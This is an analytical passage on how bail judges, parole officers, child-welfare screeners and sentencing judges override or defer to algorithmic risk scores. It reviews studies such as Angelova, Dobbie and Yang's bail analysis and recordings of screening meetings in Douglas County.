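Allegheny's screeners often seemed to decide well when they departed from a score that a software fault had made wrong. But most overrides depart from correctly calculated scores, and those could easily do more harm than good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, published in the Review of Economic Studies. They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. The 2023 working paper has the same main result and gives the method and figures in detail.

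### The missing outcomes

Court records show what released defendants did, but not what detained ones would have done. Suppose a judge detains a man whom the algorithm recommended releasing. She may have prevented a crime or jailed someone who would not have committed one, and the records look the same either way.

These are selectively observed outcomes, meaning outcomes that researchers see only for some decisions. They leave a hole in a simple sum:

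misconduct rate if everyone went free = (share released × rate among released) + (share detained × rate among detained)

The last term is unknown. Depending on its value, the share of the city's judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if all the detained defendants would have misbehaved after release, to 98 per cent, if none would have.

Parole researchers can observe what some people who were denied release do once they are free. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested an algorithm on prisoners whom New York's parole board had turned down and who left prison later, when their sentences ended. It concluded that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. Researchers can't run the same check in bail courts, because a defendant can't commit pretrial misconduct once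 his case is over.

### The court and its overrides

The city began giving judges computed risk scores in the mid-2000s. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain if the new-arrest score was 6 and otherwise to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

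Judges usually decided based on this report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. The researchers collected the reports, so they could see most of what the judges saw.

| What the algorithm recommended | Defendants who went free | Defendants who stayed in jail | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Overall, judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They did pay attention to it, since the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

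Some of the releases counted as overrides may not have been what the judge intended. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he paid money bail and as detained if he couldn't. Of the 3,142 defendants released against the algorithm's recommendation, 82 per cent had paid bail. Some of the judges in these cases may have set an amount that they expected to keep the defendant in jail.

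### How the method works

A fair comparison has to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may rank defendants exactly as the algorithm does and simply tolerate more risk. The Dane County comparison mixed the two, because the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

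gap = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same release rate

A positive gap means that the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made her decisions less accurate.

The new-arrest score of 1 to 6 is based on a finer score of 0 to 30 points. To compare a judge with the algorithm, the researchers set a cutoff on the finer score that would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. If a judge releases 80 per cent, the cutoff is the score that 80 per cent of defendants fall at or below. The researchers can't fully measure the misconduct rate of this group, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released.

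Differences between judges make it possible to estimate the missing outcomes. The court runs day and night with judges on rotation, so which judge a defendant gets within a given shift is close to random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below some cutoff, one judge releases 80 per cent, of whom 12 per cent commit misconduct, and another releases 90 per cent, of whom 13 per cent do. Misconduct rises by 1 point for every 10-point increase in release, so a judge who released everyone below the cutoff should see 14 per cent. No outcomes are missing when everyone is released, so 14 per cent is the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cutoff.

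With 62 judges, the researchers fitted a line instead of joining two points:

misconduct rate among released = a + b × share released

They read off its value at 100 per cent, repeated this for nine cutoffs and joined the results. The table sets two invented judges against the real estimates for the algorithm:

| | Share released | Judge's misconduct rate | Matching cutoff | Algorithm's misconduct rate | Gap |
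|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 79.9% | 16.0% | 17 points | 13.0% | +3.0 points |
| Second judge | 88.6% | 12.5% | 19 points | 14.2% | −1.7 points |

The last step adjusts for luck, because some judges heard only a few hundred cases and a run of well-behaved defendants can make a judge look skilled. In the raw estimates, 76 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. After accounting for how much of the spread between judges was noise, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent did worse, assuming that the true gaps between judges and the algorithm follow a bell curve. A method without that assumption gave 92 per cent.

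### Worse than the algorithm, and perhaps worse than chance

At the same release rates, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, meaning that 24 more of every 1,000 released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate the total at about 300 offences a year across the city.

They also compared judges with a rule that releases defendants at random. Its misconduct rate would be 14.7 per cent whatever share it released, because a random group resembles defendants as a whole. They estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than this random rule.

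The first finding holds up much better than the second:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
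| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

The comparison with random decisions is fragile because it depends on an estimate of how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7 per cent, the rate among the detained would have to be about 9 per cent, which would mean that judges jailed people who were, on average, safer than those they released. That is hard to believe, because the algorithm rated 42 per cent of the detained as high risk, and 29 per cent of the high-risk defendants who were released committed misconduct. But the 14.7 per cent has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points for the detained group alone, so their true rate could plausibly be near zero or near 20 per cent. The estimate is too imprecise to support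 the claim that most judges would do better by flipping a coin.

Angelova and colleagues add that releasing every defendant would have given the city a lower misconduct rate than its judges achieved. But about 6,500 more people would have been free, so by their estimates the number of people committing misconduct would have risen by nearly 600 over the period.

Comparing judges with the algorithm requires less guesswork. Judges released 88 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and about 14 per cent of those released committed misconduct. By a rough calculation, the average judge would match the algorithm only if the 12 per cent who were detained had a misconduct rate of around 27 per cent. The detained defendants averaged 13 earlier arrests, against 7 for those released, so a rate somewhat above 14 per cent would not be surprising. However, the most lenient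 judges released nearly all the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate did not rise as judges released more of them. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate at each cutoff and assumed the worst about the defendants whom even that judge detained.

The estimate that 10 per cent of judges do better than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 per cent. There is separate evidence, though, that judges differ in skill. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the first half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

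### What the better judges do differently

The estimates are too noisy to assess judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues split them into 43 who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm and the remaining 19. The group of 19 is more than a tenth of the judges, and it probably includes some who were just lucky or close to average.

Judges in the better group did not override the algorithm less often than the others. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't reliably predict who was in that group. Only a police career did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide fast without weighing alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this.

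Both groups of judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, so that each model applied them consistently, without hunches or outside information. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm. Judges in the better group had a misconduct rate 1.7 percentage points lower than their model's, while the other group's rate was 2.8 points higher than its model's, so whatever the weaker judges added to the facts made their decisions worse.

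The reports include some of the factors that judges weighed beyond the score. Among defendants with the same score, the weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, while the better judges were 3 points less likely. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number. Angelova and colleagues say that neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. A violent charge against an adult does predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave it less weight than the better judges did.

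They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 has to guess whether the defendant can pay the deposit, because the report doesn't cover the defendant's finances. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

The researchers then looked at what judges did after an upsetting case. Occasionally a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the arrest provides almost no information about the next one. After such a case, judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white defendants. Most of the people affected were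 defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not measurably decline. By the fourth shift, the release rate had returned to normal. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, although the difference between the groups of judges narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they consider when deciding on money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. This evidence is only suggestive because so few judges answered, but it is consistent with the court records.

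Judges' measured "skill" may include more than skill at prediction. The method assumes that a defendant has a fixed tendency to misbehave if released, whoever the judge is. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, the judges who order it will look like better forecasters when they are really better at managing release. The city benefits equally in either case, but the difference matters a good deal in deciding whether people can out-predict an algorithm.

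### Whether the judges had other aims

Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant because his children depend on him, which the score doesn't take into account. If her decisions are evaluated only by defendants' misconduct, this release will count against her, even though she made no error in predicting the risk.

Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence about misconduct. That makes the court a better setting than felony sentencing in Virginia for testing whether overrides improve on the algorithm. In Virginia, judges may lawfully show the leniency toward young offenders that Stevenson and Doleac found.

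Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges might care more about some types of misconduct, such as violence, than others, such as missed hearings. The share was 94 per cent when the researchers counted only arrests for violence, and 91 per cent when they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same tendency to misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges. If they were accepting more misconduct in return for racial fairness, they would tend to be less accurate.

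The researchers' reply about unlawful aims is weaker. They repeated the analysis by defendants' race, age, education and type of charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. This check would reveal favouritism towards young defendants, but it could miss favouritism towards parents or people with jobs, who may appear in all of these groups. The researchers accept that if judges do pursue such aims, the results show only that judges fall short of their legal task, possibly for reasons other than poor prediction.

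The near-random assignment looks sound, because within a shift, lenient and strict judges received defendants with similar records, charges and backgrounds. But the adjustment for shifts assumes that a night or weekend shift changes every judge's decisions by about the same amount.

The city can't tell from these results whether to stop showing judges the score, because every judge in the study had it. They might have done even worse without it.

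### Overrides in parole supervision

Parole officers override risk scores too, and one study found that some of their overrides seemed to help. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined people paroled from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. Assamidanov was then a doctoral student in economics, and Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees. The paper became the first chapter of Assamidanov's dissertation, *Essays on Crime and Law* (2024), and has apparently not been published in a journal.

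Georgia's score runs from 1 to 10. The agency recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Assamidanov and Powell focused on the 8,352 parolees with scores next to a boundary between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

| Officer's decision | Arrested again within three years |
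|---|---|
| Followed the score | 62% |
| Stricter than the score | 55% |
| Lighter than the score | 63% |

After various adjustments for the parolees' backgrounds, stricter overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lighter ones made no clear difference. The paper concludes that officers improve on the algorithm by tightening supervision where it prevents crime and saving effort where it wouldn't.

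Selective observation is less of a problem here than in bail, because everyone on parole is free to reoffend. But nobody can observe how the same person would have done under the other level of supervision, and officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that this selection makes their estimate conservative, because officers pick the riskier people for strict supervision, so the overridden group should have had *more* arrests.

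The paper's own figures give reason to doubt this. Parolees who got stricter supervision had more violent convictions but fewer earlier arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, and they were slightly older. Someone with one serious past offence may worry an officer more than a habitual shoplifter does and still be less likely to be arrested again. If so, the 55 per cent partly reflects which parolees the officers chose for stricter supervision. The paper describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, which could have solved the problem, but its main analysis compares overridden parolees with the rest. Comparing the caseloads of officers who override often with those of officers who seldom do would have been much closer to the bail study's method.

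In a far larger study, *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) interpreted a similar pattern in the opposite way. Of the 259,571 people they studied under federal supervision in the United States, officers had overridden the risk level for 10.6 per cent, nearly always raising it. Among the people whose level was overridden, the original level ranked someone who was later arrested above someone who wasn't about 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half right. The officers' revised level did so 56 per cent of the time, not much better than chance.

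Cohen and colleagues infer that officers had mispredicted. They reject another explanation, that stricter supervision kept arrests down, because the overall arrest rate was 15 per cent whether they grouped people by the old levels or the new ones. But the two rates had to match, because both groupings contain the same people. So neither study can distinguish an officer who wrongly thought someone was dangerous from one who was right and then prevented the crime.

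Much of the damage from federal overrides also came from policy. Almost half of the overrides applied a rule about people convicted of sex offences, and officers moved 93 per cent of those to the highest level. For officers' discretionary overrides, the figure fell only from 67 to 63 per cent.

### Why a bad override isn't anchoring

The accuracy measure in the bail study catches the mistakes judges make when they depart from the risk score for a poor reason, such as detaining a low-risk man because he lives in another state. It misses the mistakes they make when they anchor on the score and stay too close to it. A judge who anchored so strongly that she followed the algorithm's recommendation every time would have a gap of zero and outperform about nine in ten of her colleagues on this measure.

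Angelova and colleagues considered whether anchoring might explain the difference between the two groups of judges. If the weaker judges were more or less attached to the recommendation than the better ones, their release rates should have changed by a different amount at the point where it switches to detain. The rate fell by 16 percentage points for the better judges and 13 for the weaker ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups seem to have been about equally responsive to the algorithm and to have differed in the other information they used.

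The same judge can have both problems. She might accept a score of 2 that was based on another man's record, and an hour later reject a correct 2 because she is still thinking about a violent case from that morning. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Revealing the score only after the judge has formed a view should weaken anchoring, but it gives more influence to whatever was already on her mind. Making overrides harder would have prevented many of the bad ones in this city, but in Allegheny County it would have made it harder for screeners to correct a wrong score.

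Angelova and colleagues would rather teach judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth using, such as a defendant's ability to pay, and regularly tell them what happened to the people they released. Green and Chen's online participants became less accurate when they received feedback after every case, so a court that gives judges feedback should probably combine results from many defendants in each report.

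## What officials say and do when they see a score

Angelova and colleagues had to infer from court records why some judges' overrides went wrong. Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman instead analysed recordings of child-welfare teams making decisions in Douglas County, Colorado. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced its risk score. Other researchers have sat beside hotline screeners in Allegheny County and asked judges how they use risk scores in court.

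### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

The county videotaped 52 team meetings during its randomised trial. Eleven recordings failed to save properly, and the remaining 41 covered 207 reports of maltreatment.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average report. They first spent three minutes on the family's history, including the parents' court records, then four and a half on what the caller had said. Next, they talked for about three minutes and reached an initial decision. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to open it only after that, and consider the score before making a final decision. Wildeman and colleagues found that teams kept closely to this order.

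When the score agreed with the initial decision, teams noted the match and went on to the next report. Members said that such a score "makes sense" or "sounds about right", and the researchers never heard anyone question a matching score. Moving on quickly saves time, but it means the team misses a wrong score whenever it has made the same mistake. Allegheny's software fault could produce a false score of 3, for example, and a team about to close a report would probably have taken that as confirmation.

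Scores in the middle of the range annoyed people. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so it opened the tool and found an 8, which it thought matched its own uncertainty. A member of another team called a 12 "a very neutral number", and someone else called middling scores useless. But the screen also showed the chance of removal from home for each score, which was under 5 per cent for any score below 9 and 35 per cent for a 20. The first team could therefore have read its 8 as a chance of removal under 5 per cent, but it read the score as a point near the middle of a scale. Nobody in the recordings suggested setting a level of risk above which the team would investigate.

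A score was most likely to make a difference on these reports, because the team was undecided. In Larimer County, almost all of the apparent benefit came from difficult cases.

### Explaining away a score

Teams often guessed the score before looking at it. On one report, one person guessed 8 and a colleague guessed 15. The first person checked, found that the family didn't have much history, and stuck with 8.

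When a score surprised them, team members usually looked for what the tool had got wrong. They said it gave too much weight to history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another closed a report with the same score after a caseworker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had eventually made it home from school. Teams justified four other closures by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

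Some of these objections were sound, since the tool ignored the current report. Others were based on a misunderstanding. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the only thing in the family's past was a drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. The caseworker may still have been right that the score didn't reflect the family's recent troubles.

The complaint about history is also suspect because a team can use it to dismiss a high score when the family has a long record and a low score when the family has none. If teams can always raise this objection, few scores will change their minds.

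The researchers found two cases in which a team member questioned a decision to close a report after seeing its risk score. In the first, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one member said they were unsure because nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, a member felt uncomfortable with closing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open report to propose a single investigation of both.

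Both changes were towards doing more, which fits the trial's finding that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. Each time, the score seems to have given someone a reason to voice a doubt about a decision the team had already made.

Teams changed two decisions across 207 reports, but the score was available at only some of their meetings, so the rate of change when they had it was somewhat higher. If half the reports came with a score, teams changed about 2 per cent of those decisions.

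The researchers also tested whether teams screened in high-scoring reports more often, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.72). The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. If one report scored ten points higher than another, its odds of being investigated could be anywhere from roughly 60 per cent lower to about 80 per cent higher, within the margin of error. The test also measures agreement rather than influence, since teams could change several decisions because of the scores without producing a clear pattern across all 207 reports.

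### Whether the order mattered

Douglas County teams saw the score only after they had debated the case and reached a decision as a group. Changing that decision meant reopening the discussion, often with more reports waiting. This order may be one reason the score so rarely changed anything.

The timing of the score probably isn't the main reason. Larimer's teams looked up the score before their discussion, and they didn't investigate more high-scoring children either. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of anchoring among online participants who saw the score at the start. The recordings can't show whether timing matters, because every team with the tool had the same instructions.

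Staff knew about the cameras. In one recording, someone asks whether the meeting is part of the research, and a colleague says that this is why people are watching them. Staff did not know what the researchers wanted to find out, and they chatted freely about personal interests between difficult cases, so heavy self-censorship seems unlikely. But they may still have followed the official order more carefully than usual, or defended their own judgement harder, because they were being watched.

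The teams in the recordings were also new to the tool. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic.

### How Allegheny's screeners worked around their tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny, where staff had used their tool for about five years. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions.

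Staff said they overrode the score mainly because of the allegation and who had made it. In one case, a screener thought the score was high because the tool had counted the record of the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because of worrying details about a visiting relative whom the score did not account for. Several high scores seemed to come from separated parents who kept reporting each other. Cheng and colleagues quote a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

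These accounts support De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that screeners corrected the tool's errors using information from other sources. But the researchers did not follow the families afterwards, so the accounts don't show how often the screeners were right. An old prison record might also predict more than the worker thought.

The county told staff little about how the score worked, because the tool's designers feared that they would manipulate what they entered to get the score they wanted. The staff experimented instead. They bet on scores before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the published model:

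| What some staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They did raise it |
| Younger children get higher scores | They generally did |
| More people on a report raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged abusers raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The model had not used these records since 2018 |
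| The current allegation makes no difference | Its broad category did affect the score |

Staff were right about much of this, but their mistakes matter because they used these beliefs to decide whether a score was too high. A supervisor who wrongly thinks that public assistance has inflated a score will discount it. Staff could not explain some scores at all. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between two runs with no apparent change in the data.

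One participant correctly thought that allegations affected the score and tried not to list too many if that would raise it unfairly. This worker could influence the score without recording an override, as could the Polish counsellors who chose their answers with the result in mind.

### Following a score to avoid trouble

Some of Allegheny's staff also admitted following scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the mandatory flag. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but several people felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. A supervisor described screeners asking whether they really had to accept a report with a high score but only a minor allegation and no sign of danger. The supervisor would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

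Accepting such a report when nothing in it justifies an investigation counts as automation bias, even though the worker is acting against her own view of how much danger the child is in. Anchoring would have changed that view. Case records can't distinguish anchoring from this kind of deference, because both appear as adherence to the score.

Staff who overrode the flag also had to write an explanation. The designers hoped that this would make staff reflect and that they would use the space to report bad scores. Staff found it tedious, and some who reported a problem got a reply explaining why the score was right. Staff told the researchers that they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it. A county that saw only its falling override rate might conclude that staff had come to trust the tool.

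Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction, because the caseworkers who carried out investigations complained to them about pointless ones. Caseworkers never saw the score, so a supervisor who had accepted a report because of it could not easily explain why. One supervisor closed a report that scored 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work.

Douglas County's teams also worried about supervisors. In one recorded discussion, members feared that a report's score would lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to close it. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder version of this tension in two counties where teams discussed the score in meetings. It draws on 26 interviews, seven observations and 11 focus groups. Supervisors in particular valued the score as a source of information and accountability,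 but staff also complained that it didn't fit what callers had reported or what the law required. The focus groups included people who had developed or evaluated the tools, which may have made some staff more polite about them.

### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Pennsylvania's judges found their tool easier to ignore. Introduced in July 2020, it rates from 0 to 18 the risk that a person awaiting sentencing will be convicted again. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. Instead, a judge sees "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a report on the person's background, which might help the judge find an alternative to prison.

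Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff, for *Ghosting the Machine*. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the label, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Several judges asked her to show them where it was on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview to check.

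Most of the judges already had habits about when to order background reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report can take 60 days or more, and one judge objected to keeping a defendant in jail for weeks longer because of a computer program. Judges also disliked the idea of reducing a person to a formula, but Pruss found that this was usually a secondary reason for ignoring the tool. Some judges who ignored it were enthusiastic about a more detailed tool that their county used.

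Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached took part. They were probably more interested in risk tools than the rest, which makes it more striking that they ignored this one. Pruss has campaigned against this kind of technology, so it helps that the commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

She describes the judges' behaviour as algorithm aversion, but they may have given the label the little weight it deserved. A judge can't tell from the label whether the person's risk is low or high. Since the judges never saw a number, the study can't show whether a number would have anchored their decisions.

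Virginia's judges see an explicit recommendation, and most say they consider it. In the winter of 2017–18, Garrett and Monahan sent an anonymous survey to all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property crimes should depend partly on the risk of reoffending. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid little attention to the risk worksheets and likened them to psychics.

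Yet in the 2016 fiscal year, Virginia's judges followed only 42 per cent of the tool's recommendations for an alternative sentence. Both findings can be true, because judges can consider a recommendation and reject it. Three-quarters of the judges rated the alternatives in their area, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate or almost non-existent, and the same share said that having more of them would change how they sentenced. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the judges who reported relying on the tool followed it more often.

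Two-thirds of the judges opposed having to explain in writing why they had refused a recommended alternative. Several objected to the extra time, which one judge estimated at three to ten minutes per sentencing. Their training on the tool consisted of two slides in a presentation for new judges.

### Scores as justification

Bail judges have much less time than that. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes. A judge who had rushed into court unprepared might turn straight to the score because there was no time to read the rest of the file. Another judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, as Douglas County's teams did.

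The judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with them. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The client had allegedly used a gun with a high-capacity magazine, and the judge detained him.

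Many judges feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody. In one county they talked about a newspaper rule of avoiding any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. A score offered some protection. One judge admitted that when a victim wanted the defendant locked up, judges would sometimes use the score "as a justification" for setting a bond instead. This is close to a first-hand account of the liability that Albright inferred from Kentucky's bail records.

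When a judge cites a score to explain a release to the victim, it is still unclear whether the score affected the decision. The judge may have already decided on release, in which case the score changed only the explanation. But without a score to point to, the judge might have given in to pressure and detained the defendant. The score would then have changed the decision, even though the judge's view of the risk stayed the same.

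Judges' public statements are poor evidence that risk scores influence their decisions. In the hearings that Esthappan watched, judges routinely announced that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said they were deciding "despite" it. Suppose a judge decides ten cases before looking at the scores. Eight of the scores agree with her decisions, and she cites them as reasons. In the other two cases, she says she is deciding "despite" the score. A transcript would show her discussing the score in all ten cases and apparently relying on it in eight, although it affected none of them.

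Esthappan argues that scores mainly help judges justify harsh decisions, since nobody blames a judge for being stricter than the score. The interviews support the claim that judges use scores selectively better than the claim that they use them mainly to justify harshness. In the clearest example of a judge using a score as protection from blame, the judge was justifying a release, and a judge jailed the man with the gun despite his score. The study's evidence on harshness is also limited because it did not systematically measure how scores affected release.

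### Influence that officials don't notice

A Douglas County caseworker who was surprised by a score said it mostly didn't change their thinking. That may well be true, but people are often wrong about what influenced them. Green and Chen's online participants gave risk more weight after seeing scores but expressed less support for doing so.

Officials also have reasons to deny that scores influence them. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed remarked that judges don't like being told what to do, but none thought this applied to them. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. People this confident in their own judgement are unlikely to report that a score made it worse. The Allegheny workers who admitted following scores against their judgement are more believable, because admitting this doesn't make them look good.

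In other settings, officials may exaggerate how closely they follow a tool. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Kentucky's median judge followed the 2011 recommendation only 37 per cent of the time. The survey covered different judges and tools, so the gap doesn't prove that judges exaggerate, but it is a good reason not to rely on their answers to measure how often they follow a tool.

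Recordings do not depend on memory, but they capture only what people say aloud. A team that calls a 12 neutral and then closes the report might have kept talking if the screen had shown a 19 or no score. The team would not know this, and a researcher could not tell from the transcript. Larimer's trial detected small changes in the wording of meeting notes only because it could compare teams that saw the score with teams that did not.

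A score can also influence people before they see it, and showing it last would not prevent this. Staff in both Douglas and Allegheny counties practised predicting scores. A screener who has learned that repeated reports produce high scores may start to take repeated reports more seriously. Her first impression would then match the score more often, and she could truthfully say that seeing the score hadn't changed her mind.

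A county could detect some of this hidden influence by having each team member privately write down an estimate of the child's risk before the tool is opened and again afterwards. It would do this both in meetings where the team sees a score and in meetings where it doesn't. Writing down a first estimate might make people more reluctant to change it, so the county would also need some meetings in which members wrote down only a final estimate.
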